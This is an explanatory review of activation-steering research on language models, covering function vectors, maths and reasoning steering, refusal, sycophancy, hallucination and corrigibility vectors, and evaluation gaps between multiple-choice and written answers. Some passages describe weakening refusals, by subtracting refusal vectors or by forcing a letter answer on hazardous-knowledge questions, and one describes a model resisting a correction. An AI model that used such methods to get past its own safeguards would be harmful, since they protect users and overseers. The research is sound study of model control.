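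Accuracy with steering also correlated with accuracy without it, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.87 across the six models. Nadaf infers that the vectors redirect abilities a model already has. Steering accuracy could still differ widely between models of similar size. On naming the category a word belongs to, it was 90.2% in the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 8.5% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

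Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) studied this variation on a larger scale in *Steering off Course*, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared function vectors, which are added to an activation, with task vectors, which replace it, on eleven word tasks. They measured each vector against the model's own accuracy after five worked examples. Each figure in the table is the share of model and task combinations in which the vector recovered at least the given fraction of that accuracy.

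| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in most combinations. The search covered the layer, the strength (up to 64 times the default) and the number of heads (up to 1,024). Da Silva and colleagues always took the best result they found, so the figures tend to overstate what a developer would get on new inputs.

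The search also found word tasks that need many heads. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English worked best with 64 or 128 heads in many models. None of the architectural differences the team examined, including the number of layers and the type of attention, explained which models were steerable. Further training after pretraining tended to make function vectors more effective and task vectors less effective.

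Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method meant to improve factual accuracy. DoLa compares the next-token probabilities implied by the last layer with those implied by an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability rose in between, without adding a vector. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, it raised the share of questions on which the first Llama 7B preferred the true option from 26% to 32%. Across the ten models tested, that share rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three, even with the best settings for each model. In Qwen 2 72B it fell from 44% to 39%. The original study had reported results only for the first Llama family, and had added up scores that were not true log probabilities. On a second TruthfulQA measure, the correct calculation reduced DoLa's gain for Llama 7B from 23 points to 11.

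A steering method that seems general in one model family can have no effect in another, on word tasks as well as on truthfulness. A refusal result from one model would also need to be tested in other families before it could support conclusions about steering in general.

### What a higher maths score can mean

Arithmetic falls between one-word tasks and open-ended behaviour, because the final answer is right or wrong but the model may write hundreds of words to reach it. Several studies report that steering raises maths scores, but the gain looks less like improved reasoning in the studies with better controls.

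Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction that represents reasoning. They recorded activations on problems that the model solved and contrasted them with activations on either problems it got wrong or strings of 75 random characters. They used the main direction of the differences as the steering vector and added it at the middle layer. Pythia 2.8B improved slightly at choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Mistral 7B Instruct improved on deduction puzzles and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, though its GSM8K accuracy varied erratically with steering strength.

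The sign of the main direction of a set of differences is arbitrary, so the GSM8K gain at a negative dose does not necessarily mean the model was steered away from reasoning. A vector from the deduction puzzles raised GSM8K accuracy almost exactly as much as GSM8K's own vector did, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the vector captures something common to reasoning tasks. But two vectors that each contrast sensible problems with random characters would share a direction for "ordinary text" whatever the problems were about. To check their vectors, Højer and colleagues tracked how far the output probabilities shifted, how confident the model became and how likely the right answer was. These measures describe the size and direction of a change, but showing that the change is specific to the vector would still require a matched random control. All three tasks were reasoning tasks,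 so the study did not test safety behaviours.

In one case, steering worked by changing the first word of the model's answers. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with an average activation difference, and the model began its answers with "If". It scored 13.04% on GSM8K, while the unsteered model scored 16.38% when "If" was written at the start of each answer. In the 9B model, the vector produced "First" instead, and again did about as well as supplying the word by hand. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt beat every steering method in the study.

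Steering can also help by making the model write less. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a vector meant to reduce excessive self-checking raised a small Qwen model's score from 60.8% to 78.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A prompt asking for less reflection reached only 67.2%. The vector also shortened the average answer from 1,547 words to 1,008. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, so some of the gain may come from answers that now finish before the limit.

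That explanation accounts for nearly all of the gain in the most dramatic recent case. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen's weights, and Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to activation steering along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that removing that direction from what two layers add to the activations raised accuracy on training problems from about 9% to 33%, and a stronger version reached 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%. The direction is clearly specific to looping rather than to maths, since Qwen's score for following instructions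 also tripled, and Astra could not meaningfully improve the maths of a small Gemma model that rarely loops.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that gradient training of a small set of the same model's weights also stopped the loops, and that part of that edit acted like adding a fixed vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, one in each of the first three layers, raised accuracy on 96 problems from 11.5% to 45.8%. But the unedited model also doesn't loop when its thinking mode is switched off. On GSM8K, one of the weight edits raised the score in thinking mode from 13.6% to 56.1%, while the unedited model scored 55.5% with thinking off. The edit therefore gained over 42 points within thinking mode, but less than one point over the unedited model with thinking off. The gain did not carry over to programming, where the score went from 27.4% to 23.8% on 164 problems,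 a drop too small to show harm.

Syed also found that how well a random control performs can depend on the size of the edit. Training 1,398 randomly placed weights barely helped, while training 139,750 random ones worked about as well as training carefully chosen ones. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports a smaller gap for a method that steers selected parts of the activations. Across commonsense and maths questions, the method averaged 83.96% with its own selection and 79.08% with a random one.

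A fixed vector may still improve reasoning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors instead of averaging activations. With these vectors, the model averaged 25.8% on six maths sets, close to the 26.4% from training the whole model. The size of the gain depends on the comparison, because the untrained model scored 21.5% in one setting and 11.7% when it sampled its answers more randomly.

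*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) comes closest to comparing steering on maths with steering on a safety behaviour. It steers one model with activations translated from another, over 20 pairings, and runs the same sweep of layers and strengths on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The order of the steered models, from easiest to hardest to correct, reversed between the two benchmarks. Phi-3-Mini was the easiest to correct on TruthfulQA, with a peak correction rate of 50.0%, and the hardest on GSM8K, at 23.7%. The effective strengths also differed. On GSM8K the lowest effective strength, 0.25, was best in 99.4% of configurations, and the correction rate was zero at 0.8 or above, while steering for truthfulness still worked at much higher strengths. The ranking covers only a handful of models, but it is evidence against using maths problems to predict which models will steer well on honesty.

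### From clue words to refusal

Steering vectors for maths and refusal usually come from different methods, so they are hard to compare. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same procedure to single words and then to refusal and sycophancy.

The contrast pairs resemble the word game Hangman. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt has it guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account" and the other from "money, finance, bonds, reserve". Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's should cancel the shared clues and leave what separates a bank from a treasury. The steering vector is the average difference over about 130 such pairs. With this vector, Llama 3.1 8B used "bank" instead of "treasury" to complete a sentence about moving public reserves.

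The team did this for 15 target words, and GPT-4o rated how clearly each completion shifted to the target, from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.28 on openings that already suited the target word, 0.66 on openings that suited the word to be replaced, and 0.18 on unrelated openings. A vector of the same size made from the model's input embeddings (its starting numbers for each word) scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.24 on the same three kinds of opening, and damaged the text about ten times as much. Each vector worked on a narrow range of openings, so the team averaged the vectors from five source words. The combined vector scored 0.79 on openings that suited those words and 0.59 on openings that suited a related word outside those five.

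For refusal, the target word was "refusal" and the source words were "comply", "explain" and "roleplay". For sycophancy, the target was "honest" and the sources were "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". Wang and colleagues picked these words by hand and switched off one filter, which had been removing useful clues such as "truthful". The honesty vector therefore came from word-guessing prompts, not from examples of a model being honest. They tested the vectors on free text, using harmful requests and leading user claims from the CAA data, along with harmless prompts on which the model should comply or agree.

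| Average score, 0 to 2 | Refusal: harmful requests | Refusal: harmless prompts | Honesty: leading claims | Honesty: harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue-word vector | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

This is the most encouraging sign so far that steering results on toy tasks carry over. The procedure worked on new targets, and its vectors worked in a format very unlike the one they came from. The clue-word vectors had a stronger effect than CAA on the prompts that called for it and a weaker effect on other prompts. A difference in steering strength would not explain both results, since stronger CAA steering would probably affect the other prompts more too.

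Wang and colleagues describe the vectors as "largely quiet" on harmless prompts, but the side effect is larger than that suggests. With 100 such prompts, an average of 0.28 could mean 14 clear refusals or 28 partial ones, compared with 4 or 8 without steering. An assistant that refused 14 of every 100 harmless requests would be of little practical use.

Wang and colleagues call the behavioural results preliminary, and there are other reasons for caution. GPT-4o wrote the clues and the harmless prompts and also judged the results. The behavioural tests used one model and compared the method with only one other vector, CAA, and no matched random control. The best layer was 11 for words, 14 for refusal and 13 for honesty. Function vectors for tone also worked better at later layers, though the shift there was larger. Two behaviours are too few to tell whether a good score on words predicts a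 good score on behaviour.

In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) reversed a tool that translates activations into words, using it to turn a few words into a steering vector for Qwen3-1.7B. The method worked very well for writing in capitals or in an odd voice, but it was brittle and prone to hallucination for complex behaviours that a few words cannot capture. This is a blog post on one small model, but it suggests that success on a surface feature such as capitals is weak evidence that steering will work on subtler behaviours.

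### One direction, four tasks

All these studies assume that a vector has a meaning and that scaling the vector strengthens or weakens that meaning. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) constructs vectors that violate this assumption in ordinary language models.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding α₁v steered the model to do one task, α₂v a second, and so on. One task was to write with negative sentiment. Each strength steered only for its own task, so increasing the strength did not produce more of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that steered for different tasks and whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

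Nothing in a network's arithmetic forbids this. Networks commonly use an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and three such units can pick out a band of doses:

f(α) = max(0, α − 1) − 2·max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

This combination is 0 up to a dose of 1, rises to 1 at a dose of 2, and is 0 again from 3 onwards. Several such combinations could produce several behaviours, each in its own range of doses. Two pushes together can also have an effect that neither has alone. For example, if x and y are the sizes of the pushes, max(0, x + y − 1) is 0 when either push is applied alone at size 1, and 1 when both are applied together at that size.

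Such vectors may be unnatural, because they were trained to have several meanings and gradient descent will use any quirk of the network that serves its objective. An average difference between honest and dishonest text might still behave as a single concept. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call averages more natural. The average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and trained vectors steer better than averages while damaging the text less. Defending the distinction would require a precise definition of naturalness and a demonstration that the counterexamples don't apply to it. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may be truly linear.

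The reply refutes the claim that averages are natural by default. The proof by Mishra and colleagues also counts against that claim, since it applies to averages as much as to trained vectors. The experiments show that a steering vector can change its meaning with the dose, but not how often this happens with vectors in actual use. Hewitt's vectors were trained to have several meanings, whereas the dose curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues drew for average differences mostly rose smoothly towards one concept.

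This possibility alone changes what developers who steer models need to test. Testing a vector at one strength gives little evidence about its effect at three times that strength. Testing a refusal vector and an honesty vector separately also doesn't establish what the model will do when a developer adds both.

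## Whether multiple-choice gains appear in written answers

Developers need to know what a steered model will write, but a multiple-choice question only requires it to produce a letter. Multiple-choice questions about refusal or sycophancy still seem closer to real use than antonym or arithmetic tasks, because they concern the relevant behaviour. Researchers have tested the same steering vectors in both formats several times. In written answers, steering changes sycophancy but rarely increases refusal, and findings on hallucination (stating false or invented things as fact) differ between studies.

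### What a letter can measure

One refusal question in the CAA data asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection. Option A offers advice on rewording sentences, and option B declines to help. The refusal score is the probability the model assigns to "B", so a high score means that the model tends to choose a prewritten refusal. The score doesn't measure whether the model can start a refusal without seeing that option and keep refusing as it writes, as it must in use.

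The test also has the same format as the prompts used to build the CAA vector, which is computed from activations at the answer letter, so anything that makes the right letter more likely counts as success. In the multiple-choice tests by Hundia and colleagues, the prompt ends with "Answer: (", which almost forces the model to name an option.

A model's option letter and its written answer often differ even without steering. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models survey questions about public issues. They compared each model's most probable option letter at the first token to the option it chose in its full reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat, which many steering studies use, the two differed on 66.2% of questions, compared with 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusal was a major cause, since the smaller model declined to answer about half of the questions.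 In a test on MMLU, it refused every question about moral scenarios, although researchers could still score an answer from its first-token probabilities.

The multiple-choice format can change whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B process multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The models commit to an answer letter in their middle layers, which keeps a refusal from forming. Picking the correct letter did not predict whether a model would refuse the same question in open-ended form.

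Despite these problems, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), unlike *Don't Lose Focus*, describes multiple choice as the main way to evaluate steering. It also calls written answers understudied.

### A gap in the original results

The first CAA experiments already showed large differences between multiple-choice and written answers. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B at the same layer and three strengths for both. The multiple-choice scores are average letter probabilities, and the written scores are GPT-4's ratings from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the scores with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added.

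| Behaviour | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Hallucination | 0.39, 0.81, 0.90 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |

Moving the refusal vector from one extreme to the other more than doubled the probability of the letter for the refusing answer, but changed the written score by only 0.02 points out of 10. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the letter score but more than doubled the written score. A developer who chose vectors by how much adding them raised the letter score would have made the wrong choice both times, keeping the refusal vector and discarding the sycophancy vector.

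Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that steering evaluations should use open-ended text like that in the intended application, take account of the probabilities the model assigns to the words, allow comparison between behaviours, and compare the steered model with an informative baseline.

To motivate the first requirement, they told Llama 2 7B in its system prompt never to let users change it, and then added a corrigibility vector. When they asked it to authorise a more formal tone and offered two options, it chose the one that agreed. When they asked the same question with no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This single example illustrates that the format can matter, but not how often it does, and the written corrigibility scores in the table did rise.

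The second requirement matters because a single sampled answer can hide an effect of steering. When steered with a vector for short-term reward, the model wrote that it would prefer "the latter option", which meant waiting a year for a better car. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another run could easily have chosen the immediate reward. Without steering, none of the model's ten most probable words at that point favoured the immediate reward.

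Pres and colleagues then measured how steering changed the probability of prepared answers to 50 open questions. For each question, GPT-4 had written one answer that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. Inference-time intervention made truthful answers more probable and false ones less probable. The vector for short-term reward made both kinds of answer less probable, which looks more like general disruption than a change of preference. That conflicts with the large rise in the written score for the same behaviour. One possible reason is that Llama 2 might never write the sentences GPT-4 wrote, a limitation Pres and colleagues acknowledge. Ratings of the model's own text are more relevant to a developer.

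### Letter or meaning

Steering could raise a model's multiple-choice score without changing what it writes if the vector pushed the model towards a letter rather than towards the answer it stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) devised a way to separate these two effects in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The model reads a scenario and a key (A for taboo, B for normal, C for expected) and answers with a letter.

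The vector from taboo to expected is the average of the activations just before the answer over "expected" scenarios, minus the same average over "taboo" ones. The vectors from taboo to normal and from normal to expected were built the same way. Each vector, its layer and its strength were then kept fixed, and only the key was changed.

Suppose A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If the taboo-to-expected vector encodes the meaning, it should raise A relative to B. If it encodes the old letters, it should still raise C relative to A, even though this now favours "normal" over "expected". The meaning effect and the letter effect are the changes in these two log-probability gaps, respectively, minus the changes that random vectors of the same length produce.

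Under this key, the letter effect averaged 3.00 and the meaning effect averaged −0.33 across the three contrasts and four models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Steering therefore multiplied the odds of the old target letter over the old source letter by about 20 (e³). It slightly reduced the odds of the letter that now had the intended meaning.

| What A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
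|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original key the two effects are identical, so a researcher who tested only that key would see a gain of 4.63 and could not tell what caused it. Part of the vector's effect probably does follow meaning rather than letters. A vector that only raised one old letter and lowered another by the same amount would have a meaning effect of about −1.5 under the second and third keys in the table and 0 under the last three. The measured values are all higher, although only slightly in the last row.

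Gao and colleagues also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the order of the options. Steering towards C then favoured Z or 3, though less strongly, wherever that option appeared. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Across all combinations, the effect in Llama, Mistral and Gemma still depended more on the label's place in its set than on the meaning, while in Qwen it depended more on the meaning.

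They then looked for the part of the vector that produces the letter effect. In each model, they found between 4 and 16 directions along which a small change to the activation most alters the model's preference among A, B and C. The part of the vector along those directions has only 15.4% of its squared length but retains 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder retains 1.0%. The remainder also had little effect through meaning, so removing the smaller part does not leave a clean vector for meaning.

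Two features of this experiment make letter-following more likely than it is in ordinary CAA. Every example used to build the vectors had the same key, so "expected" always went with C, whereas the CAA datasets put the matching answer under A and B equally often. Gao and colleagues also steered about three quarters of the way through each model, but the best CAA layers in Llama 2 are a little before the middle. When they compared depths using vectors of equal length, meaning had the stronger effect at the halfway point, and the letters did at every later depth they tried.

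Depth may also explain why the meaning effect was larger on Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good. The effect was larger there under all five new keys, but Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers than on NormBank. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they used the same layers as on NormBank. The letter effect was larger on average and in every model except Qwen, whose answers followed the meaning under every new key. Qwen might have understood the task better, since its unsteered accuracy was 61% to 83%. Gemma's results count against that explanation, because it scored 64% to 67% and its answers followed the letters more than any other model's.

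Letter-following is at least partly avoidable. Gao and colleagues built vectors under all six keys and averaged them. With the averaged vector, the gain under the original key fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the model had to answer with the label itself, such as "taboo", rose from 2.85 to 3.91. The averaged vector followed the letters less in all four models, and in Llama and Gemma it now followed the meaning more. *Don't Lose Focus* uses a simpler precaution. It assigns true and false answers to A and B at random and averages the results over three assignments.

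Gao and colleagues ran a version of this test on the published CAA vectors, which come from balanced data. When they swapped the letters on the hallucination and refusal questions, the effect stayed between 0.94 and 1.10 times its original size. The vectors therefore steer towards an option's content more than its letter, so a preference for one letter cannot explain why the refusal vector fails in written answers.

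### A frozen vector under a capability limit

A vector may also fail in use because a steering strength that works on the tuning questions fails on new ones or damages the model's other abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using separate data for tuning and testing.

For each behaviour, Raj built vectors from one set of questions and used a second set to choose the layer. Raj then chose the strength, between −2 and 2, that had the largest effect while keeping lost accuracy within a limit. The limit applied to MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). Raj tried limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit on all three benchmarks. Finally, Raj froze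 the settings and tested them on new questions.

The effects on behaviour carried over to new questions. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the tuning questions and 0.124 on the new ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Three kinds of control vector had almost no effect on average: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from pairs with randomly swapped labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did.

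The accuracy limits were harder to meet. Steering each of seven behaviours up and down in four models gives 56 cases. Under the 1-point limit, Raj found a usable nonzero strength in only 24 cases, and only 9 of those (37.5%, or 16% of all 56) kept both their effect and the model's accuracy on new questions. Under the 3-point limit, 40 of the 55 cases with a usable strength kept both (72.7%), as did 43 of 56 under the 5-point limit (76.8%).

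The figure is low partly because the benchmarks are small, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, average accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is about −1 point, right at the strictest limit.

The limits protected only the abilities that Raj had included. With the settings from the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 problems, so the average loss was between six and seven problems, and the decrease was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The three protected benchmarks are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out its working. A multiple-choice test may therefore understate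 the damage from steering as well as misstate its benefit.

Changing the questions but keeping the format weakened steering less. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, which Raj had not used for tuning, the frozen hallucination vectors moved answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 cases. Raj also built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but among vectors that worked on their own topic, the typical one kept slightly less than half of its effect on the other topic.

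### The same behaviours in writing

Gao and colleagues also had models write free-form answers, as did Raj. Gao and colleagues used the published CAA vectors on Llama 2 7B and 13B, with about 50 prompts per behaviour, and took the median of three judge models' scores. Raj used the settings from the 3-point limit on all four models, with 24 prompts per behaviour and one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table shows the change from the unsteered model. The first two rows give the original GPT-4 ratings from Panickssery and colleagues, on a scale of 0 to 10. The last two give Raj's results, on a scale of 0 to 4.

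| Test | Sycophancy | Refusal | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 ratings, vector added | +0.68 | 0.00 | +0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 ratings, vector subtracted | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B, three judges, vector added | +1.74 | −0.36 | +0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B, three judges, vector added | +0.49 | +0.10 | +2.72 |
| Average of 7B and 13B, three judges | +1.11 | −0.13 | +1.60 |
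| Four models, 0 to 4 scale, vector added | +0.48 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Four models, 0 to 4 scale, vector subtracted | −0.94 | −0.37 | +0.22 |

Sycophancy moved in the intended direction every time. In Raj's test, the average score was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. The effect was larger for prompts about language research than for political ones. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the same vectors had slightly lowered the multiple-choice score, so that score would again not have shown a real change in the written answers.

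Adding the refusal vector never raised the written refusal score by more than 0.10. The models' age cannot explain this, because Raj's four models include some newer than Llama 2. The choice of judge is also an unlikely cause, since scores from five judge models across the three studies showed no clear increase. Gao and colleagues compared their judges' scores with human ratings of 180 answers and found a correlation of 0.93.

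Steering may have had little room to change how often the models refused, even though their average refusal scores are near the middle of the scales. An average can combine prompts that a model always refuses with prompts that it always answers. The scores from GPT-5.1, one of the three judges used by Gao and colleagues, changed by an average of 0.00, with a confidence interval of width 0.00. That would make sense if the model either always refused or always answered each prompt. CAA can increase refusal in written answers, as it did in the AutoLexSteer experiments, where Llama 3.1 8B refused few of the harmful requests before steering.

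The multiple-choice format may also produce a poor refusal vector. If a forced choice suppresses refusal, activations at the answer letter might reflect which option describes a refusal and little of what makes a model refuse in its own words. To test this, researchers could build one vector from activations at answer letters and another from activations on written refusals, then apply both to the same prompts.

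Subtracting the vector reduced refusal in Raj's test from 2.62 to 2.25, but it also left Llama 3.1 still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 refusal prompts. Raj removed those prompts for that model before the judge scored any answers, so the average leaves out the most obvious failures. The same thing happened on 5 of the 24 hallucination prompts when Raj added the hallucination vector.

The hallucination results conflict only on the effect of subtracting the vector. Adding it raised the score in every test, although the result for Llama 2 7B under three judges could easily be chance. Subtracting it, which a developer would do to make a model more accurate, lowered the score in the original test but raised it in Raj's. In Raj's test, adding and subtracting the vector both produced an average score of about 2.08, compared with 1.86 without steering.

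An increase in the written hallucination score when steering in both directions suggests that steering disrupted the model's recall or its text. Hundia and colleagues warn that a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination, and they discard settings that produce too many broken answers. Raj removed answers that never ended, but tested the random vectors only on multiple-choice questions, so we cannot tell whether any push of that size would have raised the written score.

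Other differences between the studies explain less. The number of prompts is an unlikely cause, since each study had about 100 comparisons per behaviour across its models, although 24 prompts cover only a narrow range of questions. Gao and colleagues used three judges, which put the average hallucination effect between 1.45 and 1.84, so the choice of judge changed the effect's size but not its direction. Raj used one judge and did not have it checked against human ratings. Model size might matter, because the large gain came from the 13-billion-parameter model and Raj tested none above 8 billion, but one larger model is not enough to show this.

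Building the steering vector from written text seems to help. Hundia and colleagues averaged activations over whole written answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting vectors, at the best layer, raised hallucination scores from 0.28 to 1.00 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.26 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.15 to 0.86 in Qwen3.5 9B. Sycophancy rose from about 0.4 to 0.89 in all three models. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, Llama 3.1 had risen only from 0.86 to 0.88, because its answers were already mostly sycophantic.

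These larger effects may not come from the written examples alone. Hundia and colleagues allowed steering strengths up to 10 and set no limit on lost accuracy, whereas Raj's settings had to preserve performance on three benchmarks. Hundia and colleagues also tried only positive strengths, so their results show that steering can increase hallucination in written answers but not that steering can reduce it. Their five behaviours did not include refusal.

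They also found that a method for checking individual answers did not carry over to written answers. In the multiple-choice tests, for three of the five behaviours, the position of an answer's activation along the steering direction showed almost perfectly whether the answer displayed the behaviour. For written answers, the same measure was unreliable across behaviours and models. A developer who had validated it on multiple-choice answers could not use it in place of a judge to check what a steered model writes.

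## Surveys across many concepts and behaviours

For each behaviour they steered in free text, Hundia and colleagues needed new contrast pairs, a search over layers and strengths, and a judge. A developer could skip much of that work if a measurement taken beforehand showed which behaviours steering can change. Finding such a measurement requires testing many behaviours, because almost any pattern will fit two or three. Several teams have therefore steered models towards dozens or hundreds of targets and compared the successes with the failures. They have found measurements that predict success fairly well for multiple-choice answers. There is much less evidence for free text, where a comparison of 50 behaviours found no such relationship.

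### Questions on which steering backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most covered a persona trait or an opinion, such as narcissism or support for deontology, and the rest covered sycophancy, truthfulness and attitudes linked to AI risk. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. At each strength they measured the log-odds of the answer that matches the behaviour over the answer that does not. They then fitted a straight line to the log-odds as a function of strength and called its slope steerability. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds by about 7 (e²).

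They also calculated a slope for each question separately, which earlier studies had not done. The slopes varied widely in every dataset. In several datasets nearly half were negative, so the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour on those questions. This variation can't be seen in an average, since a vector that adds 3 to the log-odds on half of the questions and subtracts 1 on the other half has the same average effect as one that adds 1 on every question.

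Some of the variation depended on how the matching answer was written. Vectors generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes" rather than "No". The effect of the letter differed between datasets. Steering towards corrigibility worked better when the matching answer was B, while steering towards self-awareness as a language model worked better when it was A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words when they built the vectors, so balancing alone does not remove the problem. The letter-swapping test by Gao and colleagues does not rule it out either, because swapping every letter in a balanced set leaves the average effect about the same, even if the effect on each question depends heavily on its letter.

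Tan and colleagues tested whether the vectors still worked when the prompt changed. They kept each vector fixed and added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were steerable with the original prompt tended to stay steerable with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. They find this promising because a vector that works in one setting usually works in others. This is a fair reading, but the correlation also includes datasets where steering failed in both settings, and it would stay high if every effect shrank by half. Effects were smaller on average with the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. All the prompts asked for a lettered answer, so the test did not cover written answers.

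Vectors kept more of their effect when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts, but the relationship was weak. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because developers often want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and the team concludes that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are a narrow basis for that conclusion, because steering on word tasks varied a lot across the 36 models that Da Silva and colleagues tested. Still, the correlation is a reason to look for the cause of differences in steerability in the activations used to compute each vector.

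### Agreement between contrast pairs

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work well on.

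One is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation differences from individual contrast pairs. The other is separation along the steering direction, which the team measures with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along that direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Two groups whose averages are 2 apart, with standard deviations of 0.5, have a d′ of 4 and overlap very little, while groups whose averages are 10 apart, with standard deviations of 20, have a d′ of 0.5 and overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

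Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, shows how disagreement weakens a vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If they all have length L and their average cosine with the vector is c, the vector's length is:

|v| = cL

In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable datasets, a typical difference was more than four times as long as the vector, which corresponds to an average cosine below 0.25.

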